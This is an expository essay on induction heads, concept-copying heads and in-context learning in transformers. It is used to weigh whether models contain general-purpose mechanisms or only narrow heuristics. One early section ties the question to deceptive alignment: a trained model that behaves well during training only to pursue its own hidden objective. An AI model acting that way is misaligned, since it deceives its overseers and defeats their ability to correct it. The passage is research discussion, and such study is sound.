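# Induction heads and function vectors as general-purpose mechanisms in language models

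## Attention heads, in-context learning and the question of narrow rules

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next piece of it. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network, its weights, until the predictions are good, but nobody writes down the procedure the network uses to make them. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out that procedure after training. Two of its better-known discoveries are induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern by copying whatever followed it the first time, and function vectors, which carry a description of a task from the worked examples in a prompt to the place where the model produces its answer. Both seem to do the same job whatever the text is about, so they are evidence on whether a language model works only by narrow rules, each good for particular inputs, or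 also contains parts that do one job for any input.

The narrow-rules answer is the heuristic-bundle account. *The Heuristics Hypothesis*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, defines a heuristic as "a local, interpretable, and simple function" that a network learns from its training data. In one of the post's examples, the name Michael Jordan triggers a rule that writes "Professional Basketball Player" into the part of the network's working state that holds occupations.

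In the strong form of the narrow-rules account, a network contains only narrow rules. Each rule responds to a particular kind of input and shifts the output in a particular direction, and apparent competence is the sum of many such shifts. Some tasks do seem to work roughly like this. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, traced the arithmetic of several models to a large collection of small numerical rules. In the weak form, rules also feed their outputs into other rules in later layers, and enough of them together might amount to planning or search.

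*The Heuristics Hypothesis* defends the weak form but acknowledges that almost anything decomposes into heuristics if their number is unlimited. A chess program, for example, is also many simple functions that feed one another. The weak form therefore rules out very little by itself, and a general-purpose part inside a model would count only against the strong form. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, a 2026 study of how models judge which of two quantities is larger, points out that heuristic and exact computation may coexist in one model. If so, finding narrow rules for one task tells us little about how the model performs another.

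The question of narrow rules matters to the debate on deceptive alignment because of the kind of model that scenario requires. As *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes it, the trained model must itself search for ways to reach an objective, and behave well in training only because doing so serves that objective. Carlsmith, in *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, sees at least some case that such a model needs a less brittle way of pursuing goals than other models do. The strong form of the narrow-rules claim, if true, is therefore a reason to think deception unlikely, and general-purpose mechanisms would weaken that reason.

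### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

The models discussed here are transformers, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The splits can look arbitrary. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the name "Ralph", which is one token when it follows a space and two ("R" and "alph") when it doesn't. Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers, at its own position in the text.

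Then come the layers, 96 of them in GPT-3. Every layer has an attention part and a second part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP. Each part takes in the current vectors, computes something from them and adds the result back. The running vector at a position is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

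$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the attention part has added its share. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step that real models apply before each part.) After the last layer the model turns the vector at each position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities for the token that comes next.

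At any depth, the residual stream is the starting vector plus everything the components have added so far. This makes the later experiments possible, because a researcher can remove one component's contribution, or swap it for another, and then run the rest of the computation. The stream does no processing of its own. Elhage and colleagues treat it as a communication channel, where whatever a component adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. The stream has from hundreds of dimensions in small models to tens of thousands in large ones, while a single attention head often works with 64 or 128, so two heads can add information to it without interfering with each other.

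An MLP works on one position at a time. Information moves from one position to another only through attention.

### What an attention head does

An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel and add their outputs together. Pythia 6.9B, an open model that interpretability researchers use heavily, has 1,024 heads across 32 layers. Each head performs two distinct operations.

One operation chooses where to look. Suppose the head is working at position $t$. It multiplies the vector there by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, and multiplies the vector at every position $s$ up to and including $t$ by another matrix, $W_K$, to get a key. The better a key matches the query, the more weight position $s$ receives:

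$$A_{t,s} = \mathrm{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{(W_Q h_t)\cdot(W_K h_s)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

In this query-key operation, $d$ is the dimension of the head's query and key vectors, and the softmax turns a row of scores into positive weights that sum to one. For example, scores of 4, 0 and 0 over three positions become weights of about 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02. Researchers say that the head attends to the position with the large weight.

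The output-value operation settles what to copy. A matrix $W_V$ extracts some of the information at each position, a matrix $W_O$ translates it into a form that the residual stream can carry, and the head adds up the results in proportion to the attention weights:

$$\Delta h_t = \sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\, W_O W_V h_s$$

The two operations are separable. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ affect the second formula only through the weights $A$, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ do not appear in the first. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which the model is run once to record where every head attends, then run again with those attention patterns frozen. In a model that has attention layers and no MLPs, the output of the second run is a linear function of the tokens, because the heads only copy with fixed weights. Newer models change the details (in Llama 3, groups of heads share their keys and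 values), but the division into choosing and copying remains.

The separation can cause errors. Suppose a head helps to complete the phrases "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". At both "in" and "at", it attends to "keep" and copies information that raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay". Since the copying step has no access to the word the head is attending from, the head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such bugs in their smallest models.

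A transformer with no layers can only hold a table of which token tends to follow which, with entries like "Obama" after "Barack". One attention layer adds a table of three-part patterns like the "keep" phrases. In one such model, ten of the twelve heads mostly copied tokens that had already occurred, but only to places where the table made them plausible. The strong form of the heuristic-bundle account correctly describes these models, but with a second layer it is no longer correct, or at least not obviously so. Where a later head attends can then depend on what an earlier head wrote into the stream. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in these two-layer models, and judged the models to be more like "a computer program running an algorithm" than a look-up table.

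### In-context learning and its two measures

In-context learning means that a model uses material in the prompt to predict better, with no change to its weights. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) explain in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that the term is used for two quite different measurements.

Few-shot accuracy is the more familiar measure. Each prompt contains several worked examples of a task, such as countries with their capitals, followed by a new country, and accuracy is the share of prompts on which the model gives the right capital. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) uses ten examples per prompt and 100 prompts for each of 19 tasks. It uses only queries whose answers do not appear among the examples, so that the model cannot succeed by repeating an answer it has just seen.

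Token-loss difference involves no task. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to it, so a good prediction has a low loss. Ordinary text gets easier to predict as it goes on, and the measure records by how much:

$$\text{token-loss difference} = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

$L_{50}$ and $L_{500}$ are the average losses on the 50th and the 500th token. If a model typically gave the correct token a probability of one quarter at position 50 and one half at position 500, the difference would be $\ln 2$, about 0.69. Olsson and colleagues say that they picked the two positions somewhat arbitrarily. Position 500 is near the end of a 512-token text, and by position 50 the language and the type of document are usually clear. Other choices did not change their conclusions. (They subtract in the opposite order. The version here, in which a higher number means more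 learning, is the one that Yin and Steinhardt use.)

Token-loss difference and few-shot accuracy tend to go together, but a late token can be easy to predict for reasons unrelated to tasks. For example, a surname that has already appeared four times is easier to predict the fifth time, and the token-loss difference counts that as in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not isolate specific behaviours. Few-shot accuracy has the opposite problem, since it depends on which tasks researchers include. Yin and Steinhardt found that disabling different sets of heads affected the two measures differently, and concluded that they "measure two very different things". Researchers who claim that a component drives in-context learning therefore need to specify which measure they used.

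Researchers also disagree about whether "learning" is the right word, since the model may acquire an ability from the examples or only locate one it already had. Olsson and colleagues mention the issue in passing and call it controversial. It matters quite a lot for the narrow-rules question, because a set of rules plus a mechanism for selecting among them could do well on few-shot tasks without acquiring anything new.

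### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers interfere with a model's computation to find out whether a component matters, because observation alone cannot show this. A head may attend to exactly the right token even though later layers do not use what it copies.

Ablation disables a component. To test whether 20 of the 1,024 heads in Pythia 6.9B account for most of its few-shot performance, an experimenter measures the model's accuracy on the task prompts, replaces the output of each of those 20 heads with its own average over many prompts, and measures the accuracy again. The experimenter then repeats the procedure with 20 heads picked at random. Damage of any sort may lower accuracy somewhat, so only the drop in excess of random damage can be attributed to the chosen heads in particular. Setting the outputs to zero is simpler, but the later layers may never have received that value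 in training, so the model can fail for reasons unrelated to the missing information. Yin and Steinhardt prefer the average for that reason, and report that their findings also hold under other methods of ablation.

Activation patching replaces the component's output with its output from a different run. Nikankin and colleagues use "226 − 68 =", for which the right answer is 158, and a second prompt such as "21 + 17 =", for which it is 38. Both prompts are four tokens long, so their positions line up. The experimenter runs the second prompt, saves the output of one component, and inserts it in place of that component's output while the model processes the first. If 158 becomes less likely and 38 more likely, the component was carrying something that bears on the answer. They score the effect as

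$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P^*(38)-P(38)}{P(38)} + \frac{P(158)-P^*(158)}{P^*(158)}\right]$$

where $P$ is the probability before the patch and $P^*$ the probability after it. Say the patch lowers 158 from 0.8 to 0.4 and raises 38 from 0.1 to 0.2. Each fraction is then 1, and so is $E$. A component with no bearing on the answer scores zero.

Ablation and patching are one operation with different replacement values, and Barez and colleagues treat them that way. But ablation tests whether the model can manage without a component, while patching tests whether the component's output, carried over from elsewhere, is enough to change the answer.

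If ablating a component has no effect on a behaviour, the component may still contribute to it, because networks often have several routes to the same output and another component may produce the output instead. This redundancy also limits positive results. According to Barez and colleagues, the components that researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour typically account for 60 to 80 per cent of its variation, and other components may still handle unusual cases.

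### Four tests of generality

"General-purpose" can mean several things, and a component may be general in one of them and not in another. Four tests keep them apart.

A part of a model is independent of content if it does its job whatever the particular words are. In the cleanest test of this, Olsson and colleagues show a model a sequence of random tokens and then the same sequence again. Knowing which words usually follow which doesn't help to predict the second copy, so a head that predicts it correctly must be relying on the repetition. They write that an induction head's rule "applies regardless of what A and B are", where A and B stand for any two tokens. The association between "Barack" and "Obama" is not independent of content, because it applies only to those words.

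A part is portable to new contexts if it, or its output, still works in contexts unlike the one where researchers found it. Function vectors are natural candidates. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd et al., 2023) describes vectors taken from prompts full of worked examples. The test is to add one of these vectors to the model's computation on a text that contains no examples.

The test of reuse across tasks is whether the same component serves tasks that people would regard as different, which is a matter of degree. Nikankin and colleagues found that even among the four basic operations of arithmetic, roughly 45 per cent of the neurons important for any one operation were unique to it, so more than half also played some part in another. A model could pass the first two tests and do badly on this one, for example if it had a separate copying head for each kind of document,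 each perfectly independent of content.

The remaining test is a demonstrated causal role, meaning that ablation or patching changes the output by more than a suitable control does. Many narrow rules pass this test, including the "Barack" rule, which surely affects what the model predicts after "Barack". The test excludes heads that look general on random tokens but contribute nothing to the behaviour they supposedly explain.

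None of the four concerns how sophisticated the job is. An induction head is general in the same sense as a photocopier, in that it does one narrow job on a very wide range of inputs. According to the strong form of the heuristic-bundle account, a network contains no parts with broad inputs, so even a simple copying head is a counterexample, provided that it has a causal role. Finding a model that searches for ways to reach an objective would be a much bigger discovery, and a model could contain a copying head without doing any such search.

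## How an induction head copies a pattern

An induction head depends on another head in an earlier layer. Elhage and colleagues worked out how the two interact by analyzing the weights of a two-layer model without MLPs. A previous-token head in the first layer adds information to each position about the token just before it. The induction head in the second layer uses this information to find what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. In a text of the form A B … A, the two heads make the model more likely to predict B next.

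### One sequence, step by step

An example text has five tokens: an opening marker, then A, B, C, and A again. At position 5, the model has to predict the next token. Before the first layer, the residual stream at each position holds only the token at that position.

In the first layer, the previous-token head attends from every position to the one before it, copies the identity of the token there, and adds it to the stream at the current position. Position 3 already encoded B and now also encodes "preceded by A". Likewise, position 4 gets "preceded by B" and position 5 gets "preceded by C". The head writes this information in different directions from the ones that encode the current token, so a later head can read them separately.

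In the second layer, the induction head at position 5 computes its query from the current token, A, and its keys from the notes, each of which describes the token one place back. Only the note at position 3 matches the query, so the head attends to position 3, which holds the token that came after the earlier A.

The head then copies the token B from position 3, not the note. It adds a vector to the stream at position 5 that raises B's score in the final prediction.

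The matching step is simple enough to write down. Let $e(x)$ be the starting vector of token $x$, and let $P$ be the matrix with which the previous-token head copies. If that head attends only to the previous position, the score that position $t$ gives to position $s$ is roughly

$$\text{score}(t,s) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\; e(x_t)^\top \left(W_Q^\top W_K P\right) e(x_{s-1})$$

The formula includes the token before $s$ but not the token at $s$. For the circuit to work, the matrix in brackets has to give a large number when the two tokens are the same and a small one when they differ. Elhage and colleagues checked this by looking at the matrix's eigenvalues, since a token tends to match itself better than it matches others when these are mostly positive. All the induction heads in their model had strongly positive eigenvalues, both in the matching matrix and in the one that copies B to the output.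 The check is not circular, because they had selected these heads for reading a lot from the previous-token head, and a strong connection could just as well have had negative eigenvalues.

When the current token has not occurred before, the head attends to the marker at the start of the text, where there is very little to copy, so it adds almost nothing. When the token has occurred before but is followed by something new this time, the head makes the prediction worse. Olsson and colleagues give an example from the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel. Once a model has induction heads, it predicts the last token of "The Dursleys" much better, but it does worse on the first "Mrs Potter" because "Dursley" followed "Mrs" both times before.

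Most heads in the two-layer model took no part in induction. Elhage and colleagues describe them as, roughly, a larger collection of the "keep … in mind" patterns found in one-layer models. Most heads therefore follow narrow rules, even in the model with the clearest evidence for a general copying circuit.

### Why one layer is not enough

In a one-layer model, the vector at position 3 contains B and nothing about A when the head computes its key. The attention score from position 5 to position 3 can therefore depend only on the tokens A and B and their positions. To attend to B, the head would need weights that favour B whenever the current token is A. Those weights would store an association like the one between "Barack" and "Obama", which would not help with a pair that was absent from the training data.

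Adding more heads to the same layer doesn't help, because they run in parallel and none can read what another has just written. The previous-token head has to come first. Elhage and colleagues call this key composition, or K-composition: a later head computes its keys from something that an earlier head wrote. (The second layer is necessary only because standard keys describe one position. One-layer models improved at in-context learning too when Olsson and colleagues blended each key with the one before it.)

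Olsson and colleagues report evidence of another way to build the circuit, a "pointer-arithmetic" mechanism in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. GPT-2 adds a vector for each position to the residual stream, so heads can copy a position just as they copy a token. In the five-token example, an earlier head at position 5 attends to the first A and copies its position, 2, into the stream at position 5. The induction head shifts this forward by one and attends to position 3. The copied information enters through the query instead of the keys. The behaviour on A B … A is the same, but a researcher who looked only for previous-token heads would miss this circuit.

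Many newer models, including the Llama family, cannot use pointer arithmetic because they do not put positions into the stream. Instead, they rotate each query and key by an angle that grows with its position, a scheme known as rotary embedding. In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) traced the two-head circuit in a 127-million-parameter model of this type and found two previous-token heads and four induction heads. Removing both previous-token heads reduced one induction head's attention to the correct position from 0.70 to 0.01.

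They also worked out how a previous-token head finds the previous token. Its queries and keys are nearly identical at every position, since they come mostly from a constant vector that the first MLP writes everywhere. With nothing to tell one token from another, the score can depend only on the distance $\Delta$ between two positions:

$$\ell(\Delta) = \sum_{p} A_p \cos(\theta_p \Delta - \varphi_p)$$

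Each $p$ is a pair of dimensions that rotates at its own speed $\theta_p$, $A_p$ is its strength, and $\varphi_p$ is a fixed angle by which the key leads the query. If $\varphi_p$ equals $\theta_p$, the term is largest at $\Delta = 1$, which is the previous token. The fast-rotating pairs produce this peak. Setting those pairs to zero reduced one head's attention to the previous token from 0.99 to 0.08. The induction heads rely instead on the slow pairs, which barely rotate over short distances, so these heads can match on content wherever the earlier occurrence is.

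Fittschen and colleagues then wrote the whole circuit by hand into a model with otherwise random weights. They used measurements from the trained model, taken on random tokens, but copied none of its weights. After training on 30 million words of English, this model reached a perplexity (the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better) of 70.5, compared with 88.4 for models that started from purely random weights. This is unusually direct evidence that the circuit works independently of content, since it contained no information about any English word when it was written in and still helped to predict English. However, the result comes from one small architecture, and they did not test in-context learning separately. The circuit also covers only exact repeats, matched on a single preceding token.

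### How sharp the match must be

The softmax makes every position in the text compete for attention. In the five-token example, suppose the matching position scores 6 and the other four score 0. Since $e^6$ is about 403, the match gets

$$\frac{403}{403 + 4} \approx 0.99$$

of the attention. Now put the same match into a text of 1,000 tokens. It has 999 competitors, each with a score of 0, and its share becomes

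$$\frac{403}{403 + 999} \approx 0.29$$

The match is as good as before, but 71 per cent of the head's attention now goes to irrelevant positions, and most of what it copies is an average of unrelated tokens.

In general, to get a share $p$ against $n$ competitors at zero, a match needs a score of

$$\ln n + \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

To receive a 0.99 share of the attention, the match needs a score of about 11.5 against 999 competitors that score 0, and 18.4 against a million. In long texts, the head must therefore score the match far above the other tokens, although the required score grows only with the logarithm of the length. The competitors' scores must also stay low, because if they all scored 1 instead of 0, the match would need an extra point.

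Fittschen and colleagues scaled their hand-built heads so that matching tokens scored 12 on average. If a match scores 12 and every other token scores zero, the match gets about 0.99 of the attention, even in their training texts of 2,048 tokens. Before training, the measured share was only 0.74 to 0.81, even though the test texts were just 256 tokens long. Presumably some of the other tokens did not score zero, and some matches scored less than 12.

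### Scores on random tokens

Working out a circuit from the weights is much harder in a large model with MLPs, so Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on a sequence of random tokens repeated once. The head must show prefix matching, meaning that from a token in the second copy it attends to the token that came after the same token in the first copy. It must also show copying, meaning that its output raises the score of the token it attends to.

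On ordinary text, a head that relies on memorised word pairs can look like an induction head. At a second "Barack", it might attend to the earlier "Obama" and copy it because the two words often appear together. Testing on random tokens rules this out, because most random pairs surely never occurred in training. The vocabulary in the 2022 experiments had 65,536 tokens, which makes about 4.3 billion ordered pairs.

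*Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026) gives an explicit formula for the prefix-matching score. The input is an opening marker at position 0, then $N$ random tokens, then the same $N$ tokens again:

$$\text{PM} = \frac{A_{N+1,\,2} + A_{N+2,\,3} + \dots + A_{2N-1,\,N}}{N-1}$$

Here $A_{t,s}$ is the attention from position $t$ to position $s$. The first term is the attention from position $N+1$, where the second copy begins, to position 2, which holds the token that followed the same first token in the first copy. A score of 1 means that the head always attends only to the correct position. Heads in an untrained model score close to zero, about 0.006 in tests by Fittschen and colleagues.

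Studies differ more in how they score copying. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) measures how much the vector that a head adds to the residual stream directly raises the score of the correct next token. It expresses this in standard deviations, relative to the effect on 512 random tokens that do not occur in the sequence, so a head that raised all tokens' scores equally would get zero.

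### The ablations of 2022

To test whether high-scoring heads matter for predictions on real text, Olsson and colleagues removed heads one at a time from models of one to six layers, some with MLPs and some without, and measured the change in the token-loss difference. They repeated this throughout training, running more than 50,000 ablations in total. In the models without MLPs, almost all of the in-context learning appeared to come from the induction heads.

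Removing most other heads made the token-loss difference larger. This happens because some tokens are predictable both from general knowledge of the language and from earlier text. If the ablation damages the general knowledge, the model can still predict some late tokens by copying, so the gap in loss between early and late tokens widens.

The main ablations also kept the attention patterns of all later heads fixed. A previous-token head, the first half of the circuit, contributes to induction by changing those patterns. These ablations would therefore show little damage from removing it, even though the circuit cannot work without it, so the results are evidence about the second half of the circuit.

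Olsson and colleagues rated their evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning as strong and causal in small models, both with and without MLPs. They rated their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal in small models without MLPs, and as medium and causal in small models with them. They had no ablations for their large models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, and rated the evidence for the majority claim in those models as medium and correlational.

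Later researchers have removed induction heads from larger models. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) reports that ablating the top 2 per cent of induction heads in each layer lowered in-context learning scores more than ablating the same number of random heads did. That supports a causal role but does not show that induction heads account for most in-context learning. The study also found that the strongest heads scored close to 1 in its models of 0.13 and 0.5 billion parameters, but well below 0.5 at 1 billion. Size alone is unlikely to explain the lower scores, because Olsson and colleagues found heads with prefix-matching scores of up to 0.94 in their 13-billion-parameter model.

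### Two definitions, different heads

Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour, not by the mechanism that Elhage and colleagues describe. According to *Some common confusion about induction heads*, a post informed by six months of interpretability work at Redwood Research, many people confuse the two. They combine the two-head circuit from the toy model with the finding that induction heads are important for in-context learning in large models, and conclude that researchers have explained how induction works in large models. A head that uses the two-head mechanism will pass the test on random tokens, but so can a head that uses a different mechanism, such as GPT-2's pointer arithmetic.

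The two-head explanation is incomplete even for two-layer models. In a replication published alongside the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research replaced the heads' real attention patterns with idealised ones and measured how much of each head's contribution remained. Attending only to the previous token preserved 99 per cent of the previous-token head's contribution. For the induction head, a pattern that attended only to exact A B … A matches, and otherwise to the first token, preserved about 65 per cent. Allowing it to match on two preceding tokens, as in A B C … A B, added another 10 percentage points, which left roughly a quarter of the induction head's contribution unexplained.

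According to the post, random tokens also may not show a head's normal job, because they strip out every regularity of language except repetition. A head that does something elaborate on ordinary text may fall back on induction when nothing else is available. For example, four heads in GPT-2 small rank in the top 10 per cent on both scores, yet they do different jobs when the model works out which of two named people is the recipient in a sentence. Two copy the right name to the output, while the other two influence the answer indirectly, through intermediate heads that affect where the name-copying heads attend. The test can also miss heads. In a comment under the post, its author mentions heads in GPT-2 small that depend heavily on distant context but get low induction scores.

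Researchers disagree on whether a head must both match prefixes and copy to count as an induction head. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that prefix matching alone is enough, because nearly all heads copy to some extent, so copying does little to distinguish them. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) accepts that an induction head should in principle do both, but it too selects heads by prefix matching. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) provides some support for using prefix matching alone. It compared where heads attend with a causal test of what they copy, in Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, and found the two correlated. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) provides some evidence against it. When searching for the training examples that promote induction heads in the Pythia models, it found that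 a score based only on attention identified them less well than a score that covered the whole head.

Recent measurements suggest that the choice matters a great deal. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* counts a head as an induction head if it is in the top 5 per cent of its model on both scores:

| Model | Heads | Pass both tests | Expected if the scores were unrelated |
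|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1,024 | 7 | 2.6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 1,024 | 15 | 2.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 672 | 5 | 1.7 |

The last column is simply 5 per cent of 5 per cent of the heads. The overlap is about three to six times what chance would produce, so the two scores do go together. But about 51 of Llama's heads are in the top 5 per cent for prefix matching, and 44 or so of those fail on copying. (The cut-off is relative, so the counts do not say how many heads do induction in an absolute sense. The copying score also records only direct effects on the output, so it would miss a head that works through later layers.)

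The study tested for both prefix matching and copying because the heads it was tracing, which carry a user's stated opinion into the model's answer, might have been ordinary copying heads. In Mistral, five of the twenty opinion heads passed the prefix-matching test and would have counted as induction heads on that test alone, but none passed the copying test.

The random-token test shows that a head can match and copy tokens regardless of what they are, but not whether this is its main function on ordinary text. This general ability counts against the strong form of the narrow-rules account only if the model uses it. Ablations show that small models do, but in a large model, high-scoring heads are only candidates for this role.

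### Limited capacity

The rule that A B … A leads to B "regardless of what A and B are" is an idealisation. A head with 64 dimensions has to distinguish tens of thousands of tokens, but at most 64 directions can be perpendicular to one another, so the codes for different tokens must overlap. The residual stream at position 3 also has to hold both B and the information about A without interference between them.

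A rough calculation suggests that chance overlap between unrelated tokens does little harm to matching. Two random directions in 64 dimensions typically overlap by about an eighth. If a perfect match scores 12 and other tokens score in proportion to their overlap, 999 unrelated positions together receive only around 2 per cent of the attention. Similar tokens interfere much more, and real models tend to give related tokens similar codes. A single token whose code overlaps with A's by nine tenths scores 10.8 and receives about 23 per cent of the attention.

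Copying is harder, because the version of B that reaches the last position must be precise enough to single out one token from the whole vocabulary. Scherlis found that copying in Redwood's two-layer models was partly approximate and somewhat blurred tokens with similar meanings. Several induction heads copying the same token can presumably make up for some of this imprecision. The circuit also compresses information earlier. In the model that Fittschen and colleagues analyzed, the first-layer heads that pass on each token's identity reduced about 63 effective dimensions to 25.

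Induction should therefore work better for some tokens than for others. In small models, the boost that B receives does vary widely with the choice of tokens, although almost every token gets a substantial one. I don't think many token-specific rules would explain this unevenness, though a defender of the narrow-rules account might interpret it that way.

The boost also appears for pairs that never occurred together in training, and the same small set of weights produces it for every pair. The uneven performance is consistent with a general mechanism that has limited capacity.

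### Heads that attend differently

The basic circuit also does not determine which token to copy when A has occurred several times with different tokens after it. A head that matches only on A would divide its attention equally among those tokens.

In *Not all induction heads are created equal*, Saanum and Schulz (2025) studied a cluster of induction heads in one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B. They gave the model a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times in a row. One head attended mostly to the latest repetition, another mostly to the first, and a third about equally to all of them. A fourth also spread its attention over the whole phrase, but included the tokens around the one that came next. When Saanum and Schulz scrambled the word order in the third repetition, making it useless for prediction, the third and fourth heads almost stopped attending to it.

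A harder test used three scrambled versions of the phrase, each presented three times in mixed order. All three versions contain the same tokens, so the current token alone does not identify the version. Most of the heads still attended more to the continuation from the matching version. One head at first attended to all versions equally, then switched to the matching one after the third phrase.

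A head that matches on one preceding token cannot do this. Matching on a longer stretch of text, which Scherlis had already seen in two-layer models, would explain much of the behavior, though perhaps not the delay before the switch. Saanum and Schulz suggest that an adaptive process might be involved, possibly one that uses prediction errors. They also point out that the information distinguishing a useful context from a useless one must already be in the residual stream when the induction head reads it, so earlier layers may do part of the processing. Their evidence consists of attention patterns for variations on one phrase in a single model. Without ablations, it is hard to know how much the differences between these heads affect the model's predictions.

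## Copying meanings and abstract patterns

A head that copies exact tokens is of little use for translation, where the right word may appear nowhere in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues proposed that a looser version of the same scheme could handle such cases:

$$A^*\,B^*\;\dots\;A\;\to\;B$$

Here $A^*$ is similar to $A$, and $B^*$ to $B$, but the tokens differ. If a prompt contains a French sentence followed by the start of its English translation, $A^*$ and $B^*$ might be two neighbouring French words and $A$ and $B$ their English counterparts.

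The exact-copying circuit could do this almost unchanged, since the codes it compares need not be identical. Suppose that an exact match scores 12, unrelated tokens score zero, and earlier layers have given "cat" and "chat" codes that overlap by nine tenths. When the model reaches "cat", the position after "chat" scores 10.8. Against 999 unrelated positions, it receives

$$\frac{e^{10.8}}{e^{10.8}+999}\approx 0.98$$

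of the attention, as long as there is no exact match to take it away. The similar codes that interfere with exact copying are what approximate copying depends on. Something would still have to turn the French word into an English one, either the head itself or a later layer.

### Three heads in a 13-billion-parameter model

Olsson and colleagues looked for this behaviour in their largest model, which has 40 layers, and described three heads. All three pass the random-token test for induction heads. One simply repeats earlier text.

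Another head translates between English, French and German. Partway through a sentence, it attends to the next word's counterpart in an earlier version of the sentence in another language, so its attention jumps around where the word order differs. It doesn't always directly raise the score of the correct word, and Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers process its output further. Its scores on random tokens fit that guess. It scores higher than the plain copying head on prefix matching (0.85 against 0.75) but much lower on copying (0.20 against 0.89).

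The third head matches templates. The researchers generated lines of text from four templates, such as a month followed by an animal, and ended each line with a colon and a number identifying its template. At the colon, the head mostly attends to earlier lines of the same type. After "January bird", for example, it attended mainly to "April fish" and largely skipped "grey bird", which shares a word but follows a different template. On a range of similar problems, it placed about 65 per cent of its attention correctly, compared with roughly 25 per cent for a head that spread its attention evenly over the earlier labels.

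The paper rightly calls these "anecdotal examples". The researchers didn't remove the translation head to test whether the model's translations got worse, and they couldn't trace how the heads work because the model has MLPs. They also described only heads that copy random text as well, so the examples don't show whether the model has other heads that handle meanings but can't copy random text.

### Two routes for copying a word

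*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* reports a search for attention heads that copy the meaning of whole words, because copying one token at a time does not always work for translation. The French for "potatoes" may take four tokens and the English word two, so their tokens do not match one to one, and a head that helps with this translation would have to carry the meaning of the whole word. The paper calls these heads concept induction heads, and it calls ordinary induction heads token induction heads.

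To find concept heads, the researchers used activation patching and measured its effect on the second token of a word. Take "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". The prompt contains some random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same random tokens again followed by "w". A corrupted prompt has the same second half, but different random tokens replace everything in the first half, so it contains no earlier "waxwing" to copy. The researchers take one head's output at the last random token before the final "w" and insert it at the same place in the corrupted run. Then they check whether "ax" becomes more likely after "w":

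$$\text{concept score}=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\left[P^*(c_2)-P(c_2)\right]$$

$C$ is a set of 1,024 names and phrases, $c_2$ is the second token of each, and $P$ and $P^*$ are the probabilities of $c_2$ in the corrupted run before and after the patch.

At the patched position, a token head would carry the next token, "w". This would not help predict "ax", because the corrupted prompt already supplies the "w". A head that makes "ax" more likely must therefore have carried information about the rest of the word, which later layers then used at the next position. For token heads, the study used random tokens instead of words and measured the effect on the next token.

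The researchers scored every head in Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b. Few heads ranked high on both scores, which were negatively correlated in three of the models and uncorrelated in Llama-3-8b. To check that concept heads were not just copying several arbitrary tokens at once, the researchers also measured effects on the second token of random sequences. In every model, the largest of these effects were at most a third as large as those for real names.

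The two kinds of head also attend to different parts of a word. When Llama-2-7b is about to copy "windowpane" (three tokens, "window", "p" and "ane"), its token heads attend to "window", while its concept heads attend to the last token, "ane", where models tend to store the meaning of the whole word.

Single heads have very small effects on this test. The top concept head in Llama-2-7b raises the probability of the second token by only 0.0011 on average, and that is about ten times the score of the runner-up. The better evidence comes from removing many heads together. The researchers gave the models a numbered list of ten words and then the start of a parallel list, which might contain translations, synonyms, antonyms or the same words again. They ablated the top-ranked heads and measured how often the model got the next word right. In Llama-2-7b, the results were:

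| Task | Without concept heads | Without token heads |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Accuracy drops | Little change |
| Copying nonsense tokens | Little change | Accuracy collapses |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |

This is a double dissociation, which is much more informative than either result alone. Removing token heads harms token-by-token copying more than translation, so the damage to translation from removing concept heads can't be explained by translation simply being the more fragile task. The model can still copy English words after either ablation because it can copy them by meaning or token by token.

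The study takes its name from a similar psychological model of reading, in which people can sound out a word's letters or recognise the word whole. One patient with brain damage read "canary" aloud as "parrot". Llama-2-7b does something comparable when 32 of its token heads are removed. Asked to repeat a sentence containing the phrase "borrowing a kind of opalescent light from my poet's fiery orb", it wrote "borrowing from his fiery orb a kind of opalescent light". After the same treatment, Llama-3-8b rewrote a loop that collects every second item in a list as a shorter expression that does the same thing.

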